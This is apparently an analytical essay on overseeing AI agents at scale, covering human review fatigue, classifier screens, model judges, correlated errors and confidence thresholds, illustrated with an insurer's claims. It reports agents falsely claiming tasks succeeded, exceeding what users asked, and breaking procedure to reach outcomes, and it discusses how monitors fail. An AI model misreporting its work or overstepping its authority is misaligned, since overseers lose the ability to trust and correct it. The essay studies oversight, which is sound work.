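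In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same decline over months, using 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers in open-source projects. Approval rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Comparing each person's earlier and later periods gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell between January and June 2025, so the reviewers did not simply become more lenient in general.

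However, the agents' code may have improved. All four main agents in the study received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They read the drop in comments as a sign of less inspection, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Their data show that reviewers' behavior changed, but not whether the change was a mistake.

### Experiments outside programming

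Several recent experiments come closer to the insurer's work. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 960 requests from simulated agents that handled email, documents and purchasing. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoice rows.

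People who saw a prompt describing only the next action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43.3%. A third group saw all of this plus the user's original instruction and a log of every earlier step, and approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, but organised to show the consequence, which was that the action would send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. This group approved 24.2%. Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from supplying the evidence. Approvals were about 8 percentage points lower still when the evidence was organised around the consequence, with a 95% interval from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase.

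With better evidence, the median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The drop in approvals looked small because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, but at the insurer only 2% of decisions are wrong. If its reviewers behaved the same way, moving from the plain prompt to the organised one would stop about 62 more wrong decisions a day and lead reviewers to reject about 570 more correct ones. Reviewers who expect few errors would probably reject less, but a company that counts only the errors caught would miss any correct decisions they rejected.

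In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who reviewed each action individually still allowed 40.3% of these seven. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Almost 90% allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, participants allowed about 32%.

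Trained professionals also miss errors when they review AI output. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of them on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

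The table applies each study's miss rate to the insurer's 200 wrong claims a day. The tasks differ too much for any row to serve as a forecast.

| Study | What people reviewed | Errors let through | Wrong claims missed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming commands | 86.4% | 173 |
| PcMED Project | Draft replies to patients | 66.6% | 133 |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | Office tasks | 55.0% | 110 |
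| Yan, approval of every action | Personal errands | 40.3% | 81 |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | Office tasks | 24.2% | 48 |

Other evidence from medicine is more favourable to human review. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors in those notes were common, and reviewers could compare the text with what had been said. Omissions were harder to spot because the text gave no sign of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials clinicians seldom used AI drafts and nearly always edited the ones they did use. They were not approving drafts automatically, although a clinician who edits a draft for tone can still leave a wrong dose in place.

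People can therefore find errors when errors are frequent and they have what they need to check. The insurer's handlers have the receipt and the policy, but only one claim in 50 has an error to find.

### Approval without review

When V × L exceeds C, either claims wait in a queue, which causes its own problems, or reviewers speed up. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes what happens when reviewers on software teams speed up. At low volume, a reviewer reads and runs the code before approving it. As volume rises, the reviewer has less time for each decision and relies on whatever is fastest to check, usually a mark showing that the automated tests passed. The approval button and the record it creates stay the same. Eventually the reviewer still has the authority to approve code but no longer understands what they are approving.

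Romanchuk and Bondar argue that extra automated checks can make this worse, because they add green marks without giving reviewers more time. If the insurer's 50 reviewers have 2.1 minutes per claim, they may look only at the green marks for format, duplicates and policy limit, and never open the receipt. A suitcase claim with a misread date could pass all three checks, and the day's records would still show 10,000 human approvals.

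Romanchuk and Bondar argue conceptually, without data, that review stops working altogether beyond some threshold. The evidence from patent offices that Naito cites fits a gradual decline better. When a promotion left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they still examined applications, but they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were of lower average validity.

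Managers can easily misread a decline like this because they see only the errors that reviewers catch, which number V × p × d. If reviewers catch 90% of the insurer's 200 daily errors, managers see 180 corrections. If hurried reviewers catch 30%, managers see 60, and the agent appears to have improved.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to reach their own judgement. The insurer could begin by looking at approval times in its logs. If a check takes 6 minutes and the median approval took 40 seconds, at least half of the approvals were too quick to include a full check.

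Romanchuk and Bondar see three options: limit the number of decisions to what people can verify, make someone responsible for batches or for the whole system, or openly let the system decide. Each has a trade-off. The question of who is responsible for a nominal approval belongs with the decisions that need individual review.

### The case for better-supported reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that human oversight of agents is failing, and blame how companies design and use the systems. A typical permission prompt interrupts people in the middle of their own work. They must judge a technical action as an expert would, remember what the agent did earlier and foresee the consequences. They see the agent's proposal before they have formed a view, which pulls their judgement towards it. Their employer may also reward them for volume.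 On this view, Anthropic's testers showed how people perform under bad conditions, and the result is weak evidence of what human reviewers could achieve in better ones.

Good evidence supports this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format it examined. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them, including 80 where the user had allowed actions without prompts and 31 where the prompt did not show what the command would do. Such reports leave out the accidents that approval prevented. But Hossain and colleagues cut unsafe approvals by more than half by changing what people saw, and the court tool improved both speed and accuracy.

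Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the workplace. Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the agent's. They could review related actions together, with machines handling the checks that need no judgement. Managers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, drop volume targets and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from reviewing it. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers find them. If the insurer planted 200 wrong decisions over a month and its handlers caught 150, it could estimate d at about 75%, give or take six points. The planted decisions must never reach a customer, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn this kind of monitoring into surveillance of staff.

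Mitchell and colleagues also worry about the loss of skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the more a system does, the less practice its operators get for the rare cases when they must take over. A handler who approves the agent's decisions all day no longer practises deciding claims, and a new recruit may never learn. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on fading expertise, developers' own accounts, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help. The essay finding is far from showing that claims handlers get worse at judging claims, but the mechanism is plausible. As a precaution, each handler could spend half an hour a day deciding five claims without seeing the agent's answer, which would also give the insurer independent decisions to compare with the agent's.

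Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise one by one. They argue that better explanations would not be enough on their own, because no display can fix the fatigue of a long shift. They also doubt that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. Developers often train models on human approval, so tired reviewers who approve whatever reads smoothly could teach a model to write smoothly. The paper presents this feedback loop as a hypothetical risk.

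Support for reviewers can also fail. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied interfaces for checking an agent's steps. According to Hossain and colleagues, one design helped people find errors faster but also gave them more false confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and looked over the results, yet could still miss a hidden defect because none of their checks was the kind that would reveal it. They felt about equally confident on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely. Reviewers can be active and still check the wrong things, so a good tool has to point them to the evidence that could show the decision is wrong. For the suitcase claim, that means showing the date on the receipt beside the date the agent extracted.

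Many of the remedies also take up reviewer time. Ten minutes of rest in every hour would raise the insurer's staff from 143 people to about 171. A handler who must decide a claim before seeing the agent's decision does the whole job by hand, so the agent saves no labour. Mitchell and colleagues include in their list limits within which an agent may act without approval, so that people can keep their attention for decisions that need judgement. They do not defend a human check on everything. They make a strong case for reviewing well, but doing so makes it harder to review all 10,000 claims.

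### Fewer, larger reviews

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may think harder about a few substantial questions than about hundreds of small ones. But a plan is also easier to read than a command, and it is easy to change because the work has not started. Users may also reject a plan because they would prefer another approach. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they approve.

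In Yan's experiment, reducing the number of prompts did not appear to make people more vigilant. A second group had a model that screened the actions first and asked about only 10 of the 18. They approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the task, no better than the 40.3% among people who reviewed every action individually. A third group set standing rules in advance, such as "never" for deleting files, and saw 10.9 prompts on average. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved 66.8% of the actions beyond the task that came up. This group is harder to compare with the others because Yan assigned some of its members later, without randomisation, and their rules determined which actions they saw.

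Where a review falls in the process may matter more. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, once with a single check at the end and once with intermediate checks. A mathematical model chose when to schedule the intermediate checks by balancing time spent checking against time spent redoing work. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of 20 and nobody looks until the end, it must repeat 16 steps. A check after step 10 reduces that to six. Intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The study measured time and preference for work that an agent can redo, so the results may not apply to actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a refusal letter.

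Approving a plan also leaves the execution unchecked. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a receipt. Mitchell and colleagues report in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

A plan for each claim would be useless to the insurer, since every claim follows the same four steps. The insurer could instead have handlers review claims in batches. A handler who spent half an hour comparing 50 luggage refusals might notice that the agent treats every broken suitcase frame as wear and tear, a pattern that 50 handlers with one refusal each could easily miss. But half an hour for 50 claims allows only 36 seconds per claim, which is too little to check each receipt against the extracted date.

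## Automated checks on every decision

People cannot review 10,000 claims a day well, but machines might. Some products already use machines to screen an agent's actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system, of the kind that outperformed the 1,053 testers. Fixed rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's own project, which are easy to inspect with version control. A language model classifier judges almost everything else.

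The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reasons at length about whatever the first one flagged, which cut the false alarms to 0.4% but increased the misses. In 52 real cases where the agent went further than the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

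Machine review at this scale is therefore practical. How much it achieves depends on what each check compares the decision with.

### Kinds of check

The table lists four kinds of check, from the most certain to the least, with examples from the suitcase claim.

| Check | Example | What a pass establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and arithmetic | The payment equals the loss minus the deductible | The figures are consistent | Whether the figures are true |
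| Permission and policy rules | The payment is under the limit for luggage | The action breaks no rule that someone has coded | Cases that nobody foresaw, and terms that need judgement |
| Comparison with source records | The policy was in force on the date in the airline's damage report | The decision matches a separate record | Whether the record is right |
| A second model | A model reads the file and judges whether wear and tear broke the frame | Another model found no fault | Whether both models made the same mistake |

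Badagi and colleagues recommend running exact checks first and using a model only where the meaning of a text matters. Code is cheaper than a model and gives the same answer every time. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) says a coded check takes microseconds and a model judge takes seconds.

Many rules combine questions that code can answer with questions that need judgement. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If a programmer replaces that judgement with a search for any mention of a conflict, the system will certify compliance that nobody has assessed. Using a model to check the deadline is a less serious mistake because it only wastes money.

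A company with thousands of rules might ask a model to sort them by whether code can check them. Rhodes had four models do this for 832 conditions taken from laws, guidance and other sources. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases and poorly on regulatory text. On 73 conditions from a credit agent in use, all four tended to label too many as checkable by code. When all four agreed that code was enough, they were right 83% of the time, but labelling every condition "checkable" would have been right 67% of the time. The four models were fairly old, but a newer reasoning model made this mistake even more often. An insurer with a few dozen luggage rules would do better to have its own experts sort them once.

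A check depends on the source of its data as much as on its rule. The credit agent itself filled in the field that recorded a customer's consent, so a check that reads only that field cannot show whether the customer consented. For the same reason, a check for a misread receipt has to use the receipt itself or a record that the agent cannot change.

Checking an agent's claims against an independent record can reveal failures that the agent reports as successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a database recorded what the agent had done. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent told the customer that the job was done when the database showed otherwise. If an agent claimed that a refund had gone through, for example, a database query would show whether it had.

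Model judges that read the conversations did little better than guessing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none of five judge models scored above 0.65 with any instructions, even when given the full task specification. They treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. A simple program that Advani trained on word frequencies outperformed the judges. By flagging 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false claims of success, against 13% for the best judge, and it took about a millisecond per conversation instead of four seconds. However, half of its flags were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when moved between airline and retail conversations.

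### The argument against checking every step

In a March 2026 O'Reilly article, Varun Raj, a cloud and AI engineering executive, argues against passing every step through a control layer. He warns that if every reasoning step needs approval, the system becomes unusably slow or its engineers quietly bypass the controls. He lists four problems with this approach: delay, a single point of failure, false alarms, and coordination work that grows faster than the system. Raj still wants constant observation, and would require consequential actions, such as those that affect customers, to pass a check before they proceed.

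The delay from these checks is often harmless. If a model judge takes four seconds and checks all four steps of a claim, it adds 16 seconds to a process that customers expect to take hours. But the same check on every action would add about 13 minutes if an agent took 200 actions while a programmer waited. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead in three systems of cooperating agents working on mathematics and programming. Reviewing work and choosing which agent should act next took between 29.5% and 46.1% of the running time, so at worst the systems took nearly twice as long as the work itself needed.

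Using the slow judge selectively reduces the overhead. Wang and colleagues first checked work with a decision model, which picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, and sent only what it flagged to a full language model. Together with a more efficient way of choosing the next agent, this cut the language models' token use by 12.7% to 54.6% compared with one of the three systems, and accuracy stayed within 1.34 percentage points. The decision model flagged 91% to 95% of the errors the researchers planted, though these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

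A Google Cloud outage in June 2025 illustrates Raj's warning about a single point of failure. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that a fault in the system that manages requests and checks them against policy disrupted Gmail, Drive and outside services such as Spotify. Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, traces the fault to new policy checks that Google had released two weeks earlier without proper error handling. A later policy change triggered it. According to a copy of Google's report on the status page of Ventrata, a ticketing company, Google planned to keep the checks but make the system "fail open", so that requests still go through when a check breaks down.

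An insurer can choose to fail closed, holding claims until its checks are working again. If the checks stop for an hour, about 417 claims will arrive in that time, and the agent will get around eight of them wrong. Failing open would expose the insurer to about $1,700 of errors, while failing closed would make the 417 customers wait up to an hour, which hardly matters for a claim on a broken suitcase. The same delay would matter much more at a shop's card terminal, which would need a different policy.

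Raj first says that coordination overhead grows "superlinearly", meaning faster than the number of steps, and later that checking everything becomes "exponentially expensive". The article gives no data or derivation for either claim. The first is plausible in some designs. If each check takes one unit of work, checking 20 steps takes 20 units. If each check also rereads all the earlier steps, the total is 1 + 2 + … + 20, or 210 units. Coordination between every pair of agents grows in much the same way, from 45 pairs among 10 agents to 190 among 20. Exponential growth would require each extra step to multiply the work. If the work doubled every time, 20 steps would take more than a million units. That could happen if a check had to cover every possible combination of future actions, but checking only the proposed action doesn't require this. The insurer's claims are also separate from one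 another, so twice as many claims take about twice as much work to check.

False alarms are the most serious of the four drawbacks, because each one takes up human time that the checks were supposed to save. The chance of at least one also grows with the number of steps. At Anthropic's 0.4% rate, an agent taking 200 harmless actions that all went to the classifier would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. Claude Code can usually continue after one, because the agent gets the reason for the refusal and tries another way. A person steps in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. An insurance claim can't be retried another way, so a flagged claim normally goes to a handler.

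### Screening 10,000 claims

If the insurer's screen catches 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, most of the claims it flags will still have been decided correctly.

| | Wrong decisions | Correct decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Passed | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged decisions are wrong, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one. A small percentage of a large group outweighs a large percentage of a small one. The general formula is:

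flagged share = (error rate × catch rate) + (correct rate × false-alarm rate)

The share of claims sent to human review is (0.02 × 0.90) + (0.98 × 0.05) = 0.067, or 6.7%. Reviewing them takes 67 hours a day, which requires about 10 people, compared with 143 for full review. The released-error rate, the share of wrong decisions among those released without human review, falls from 2% to 0.21%.

Screening saves money when

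error rate × catch rate × d × (cost of an error) > (cost of the screen per claim) + flagged share × (cost of a human check)

where d is again the share of errors that reviewers catch, in this case among flagged claims. If the handlers catch them all, the left side is $3.60 a claim and the human checks cost $0.335, so the screen pays for itself at any price below about $3.26 a claim. Over a day it would prevent $36,000 of losses for $3,350 of human work, plus its own running cost. If the handlers miss two thirds of the errors, as the doctors did with their draft replies, the screen has to cost less than about $0.86 a claim. Full review could not pay at these prices, but the screen can, because it gives the handlers a pile in which 27% of decisions are wrong.

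If the handlers catch every flagged error and the screen itself costs nothing, the false-alarm rate could therefore reach about 72% before the human checks cost more than they saved. The insurer would run out of staff at a much lower rate, since each extra percentage point adds 98 claims and almost 10 hours of work a day. The insurer should look at the rate for the whole claim, because running the same 5% check separately at all four steps could flag 18.5% of correct claims at least once, or about 1,800 a day instead of 490.

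The same screen is less worthwhile when the agent makes fewer errors. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.2%, the screen would flag 517 claims a day, of which only 18 would be wrong. It would prevent $3,600 of losses for $2,585 of human work. The handlers would again be searching for rare errors, about one in every 29 flagged claims.

### How model judges perform in business

The 90% and 5% are invented. Code can beat them on questions that code can settle, but the evidence on model judges varies widely.

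*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes judges that Meta uses to assess agents answering merchants' customers. A judge's score is its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that its flags carry no information. The insurer's imaginary screen scores 0.85. Meta's judges had been in production for over a year before anyone audited them against independently reviewed conversations. In that first audit, they scored −0.022 at spotting cases where the agent had failed although it had the information it needed. Every component had looked acceptable, and the people working alongside the judges had been compensating for the failure. Over three further audits, the score rose to 0.55.

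A judge at that level can still be worth having. For example, a judge that caught 65% of wrong claims and flagged 10% of correct ones would send 1,110 claims to handlers. If the handlers caught every error among those claims, the judge would save the insurer about $20,000 a day before its own cost, but it would let 70 wrong claims through.

At Meta, a person and an automated judge were more accurate together than either was alone. Each labelled a conversation without seeing the other's answer, and a stronger reviewer settled any disagreement. For one agent, this procedure was correct about task completion 82.1% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the judge alone and 67.9% for the person alone. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals. The procedure needs a person for every conversation, so the insurer could not use it on all its claims.

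A model judge can also detect an error without the system acting on it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 generated test conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, such as orders that the agent mishandled after the customer had confirmed them. The automated gate passed all 100. In a larger set of 220, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, and the gate again passed every conversation. The gate was connected to crashes and a few fixed assertions but not to the judge. The judge's scoring form also had no category for mistakes with the order, so the judge recorded nearly all of them under "brand voice". Both faults are easy to fix, and an insurer can test for them by sending a claim with a known error through the whole system.

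*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It used a model judge to find customer-service agents that reached the right outcome by breaking the rules. Researchers checked 150 of the judge's assessments by hand and confirmed 89.3%. When they stopped counting runs that broke procedure, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, so the judge was finding problems that an outcome check alone would miss. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested leading models as judges, using detailed criteria for research and programming work, and still found substantial noise. Taking a majority vote among judgements helped, but each additional vote helped less.

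### Why two models make the same mistakes

Two mediocre checks would together make a very good one if their errors were unrelated. Suppose the insurer adds a second screen that also catches 90% of errors. If its misses were independent of the first screen's, it would catch 18 of the 20 wrong claims that the first missed. If it misses 80% of those 20 claims, it catches only four.

Models learn from much the same text, and some inputs, such as a blurred receipt, are hard for all of them to read. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.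 This is a particular problem for judges, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the agent marks the agent's wrong answer as correct.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families decided how one sentence bears on another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about

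k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.18. However many similar judges joined, the panel could never be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. It was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so the error rates would not carry over to routine claims. The dependence between the judges is the more general finding, and it held up on three other datasets.

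AI judges with different designs can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models with three language-model judges on nine sets of human-graded work. The language models repeated 96.0% of the errors about which one decision model was most confident and 86.5% of those for the other, compared with about half if the judges' errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may reflect grading habits that the written criteria left out. Sending uncertain cases from a decision model to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cut-off in hindsight. It saved money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

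An insurer gains more from checking a claim against separate evidence than from having a second model read the same file. If the agent misreads the date on a blurred receipt, a second model may well misread it too, but the airline's damage report gives the date independently. Hiding the agent's explanation from the judge also helps. Anthropic shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, and found that adding the agent's text and tool results made the classifier worse.

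### What a pass is worth

The screen leaves 9,330 claims that no person has looked at. The insurer would like to conclude that 20 of them are wrong, but that figure depends on the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which somebody has to measure. The number of flags is a poor substitute. Rearranging the formula for the flagged share gives

error rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

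With 6.7% of claims flagged and the assumed rates, the estimated error rate is 2%, or 200 wrong claims a day. If the false-alarm rate is really 6%, one point higher than assumed, the same 670 flags imply an error rate of 0.8%, or 83 wrong claims a day. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true error rate if a screen flags nothing, as happened with the coffee brand's gate.

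The remaining errors are also unlikely to be random. If the agent and the screen both treat every broken suitcase frame as wear and tear, all of those wrong refusals will pass. Handlers who open only flagged claims will never see them, so the problem will be missing from their records. Handlers use their time much better with the screen, but the insurer still has to open some of the claims that passed to find out how many are wrong.

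## Confidence thresholds for releasing or escalating a decision

The screen in the last example either passed a claim or flagged it. A confidence score is a number meant to indicate how likely a decision is to be correct, which lets the insurer set a minimum score for a decision to take effect, called the confidence threshold. The agent releases claims that score at or above the threshold and escalates the others to a handler with authority to decide.

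Researchers call this selective prediction because the system answers only some of the cases it receives. Its two measures are the released-error rate, also used for the screen, and the automation rate, the share of cases the AI completes without human review. Raising the threshold cannot increase the automation rate. It lowers the released-error rate only if decisions with higher scores are correct more often.

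### The cheapest threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent's decision on a claim is correct. Releasing the claim risks a $200 error with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × $200. Escalating it costs $5, if the handler always decides correctly. At p = 99%, release costs $2 on average and is the better choice. At p = 90%, it costs $20 and review is better. The two costs are equal at p = 97.5%. In general:

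threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the scores are exact probabilities. It depends on the ratio of the two costs, not on how often the agent errs overall. If an error cost $2,000, the threshold would be 99.75%, and at $20 it would be 75%. The insurer may therefore need more than one threshold. If a wrong refusal cost $500 and an overpayment $80, refusals would need a score of at least 99% and payments at least 93.75%.

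Suppose the agent's scores are exact and the day's 10,000 claims fall into five groups.

| Chance of being correct | Claims | Wrong decisions | Expected loss per claim if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 8,000 | 40 | $1 |
| 98% | 1,000 | 20 | $4 |
| 94% | 500 | 30 | $12 |
| 85% | 400 | 60 | $30 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | $100 |

With a threshold of 97.5%, the agent releases the top two groups and handlers receive 1,000 claims, which contain 140 of the 200 errors. The reviews cost $5,000 and the 60 released errors cost $12,000, so the daily total is $17,000 instead of $40,000. The automation rate is 90% and the released-error rate is 0.67%. Reviewing the 98% group as well would cost another $5,000 and prevent only $4,000 of errors.

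These savings depend on the scores being right. If every score were five points too high, the claims with a 94% chance of being correct would score 99%, so the agent would release them and the daily cost would rise by $3,500. If every score were five points too low, even the best claims would score 94.5%, so all 10,000 would go to handlers, adding $33,000 a day. Underconfidence can therefore be more expensive than overconfidence when an agent is usually right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction costs more the larger it is.

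### When reviewers miss errors

The formula also assumes that every escalated claim ends in a correct decision. If handlers correct only a share d of the errors that reach them, a review prevents an expected loss of (1 − p) × d × $200, and the threshold becomes:

threshold = 1 − cost of a review / (d × cost of an error)

If handlers catch half the errors, the threshold falls from 97.5% to 95%. If they catch a third, as the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies did, it falls to 92.5%. The insurer releases more claims because reviews catch fewer errors, not because the claims are safer. In the example, handlers who catch half the errors leave 70 of the 140 uncorrected, and the daily cost rises from $17,000 to $31,000.

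Handlers can also overturn correct decisions. If they catch half the errors but wrongly overturn 2% of the correct decisions they see, at a cost of $200 each, the threshold falls to about 91.3%. The insurer therefore has to measure its handlers' accuracy as well as its agent's before setting a threshold. One way to estimate d is to plant errors among the decisions handlers review.

Staffing can override all of this. If handlers have time for only 400 claims a day, they should take the lowest-scoring claims first, and the threshold is the score they reach when time runs out.

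### Where scores come from

A language model does not automatically attach a reliable probability to its decisions. The table lists the main ways to get a confidence score for the suitcase claim.

| Source | How it works | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model reports a percentage along with its decision | One call to any model | The percentage is often too high |
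| Token probabilities | Software reads how much probability the model gave to "pay" and to "refuse" as its next word | Access to those probabilities | Many commercial services withhold them |
| Agreement across runs | The model decides the claim five times, and the score is the share of runs that agree with the majority | Several times the computing cost | A model can make the same mistake every time |
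| Verifier | A second model, or a program trained on past claims, scores the decision | Another model or labelled cases | It may share the agent's blind spots |

Matsnev (2026) argues in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that stated confidence is often the only practical choice for agents built on commercial model services. The alternatives need labelled training data, repeated runs at every step, or access that suppliers do not give.

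Test results differ on which source of confidence scores is best. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven openly available models mark students' science answers. The study measured calibration, or how closely confidence matches accuracy, by grouping decisions with similar confidence scores and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its accuracy. The average gap was 16.6 percentage points for stated confidence, 22.9 for agreement across five runs and 23.5 for token probabilities. Agreement did poorly partly because all five runs agreed on 89.5% of the answers, so those marks received a confidence score of 100% whether they were right or wrong.

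Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, found the reverse in an assistant that handles price quotes for a sales team. Token probabilities were off by 1.6 points, while the same model's stated confidence was off by 12.5. The studies used different models and tasks, so an insurer has to compare the two sources of confidence scores on its own claims.

A single score can also mix two kinds of doubt. The agent may be unsure whether wear and tear broke the suitcase, or it may be missing the purchase date. A handler can settle the cause, but only the customer can supply the date. Matsnev asked agents to score the two kinds of doubt separately, in tests where half the tasks lacked necessary details. On simulated household tasks, the agents' combined score for asking for clarification when they needed it, and only then, was 73% higher than with a single confidence score, averaged over five models.

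Scores for the separate steps are not enough to decide whether to release a claim. If four steps are each right 99% of the time, all four are right between 96% and 99% of the time, and the 97.5% threshold lies inside that range. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of up to 50 steps by four models and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence late in the run. The insurer should therefore score the finished decision and compare that score with the final outcome.

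### Good order, wrong numbers

A confidence score can be a poor estimate of the probability of success and still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. On the 87 conjectures that were still open and clearly stated, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%). Forecasting 50% every time would have given a smaller squared error.

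Yet the forecasts carried information. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.714, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With only nine successes, this estimate is rough, but the gap between 61.7% and 10.3% is still far too large to be chance. Forecasting whether a proof will turn up also differs from judging a finished decision.

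Perfectly calibrated scores can also be useless. The insurer's agent gets 98% of its decisions right, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every claim a score of 98%. But those scores would give the insurer no reason to review one claim before another.

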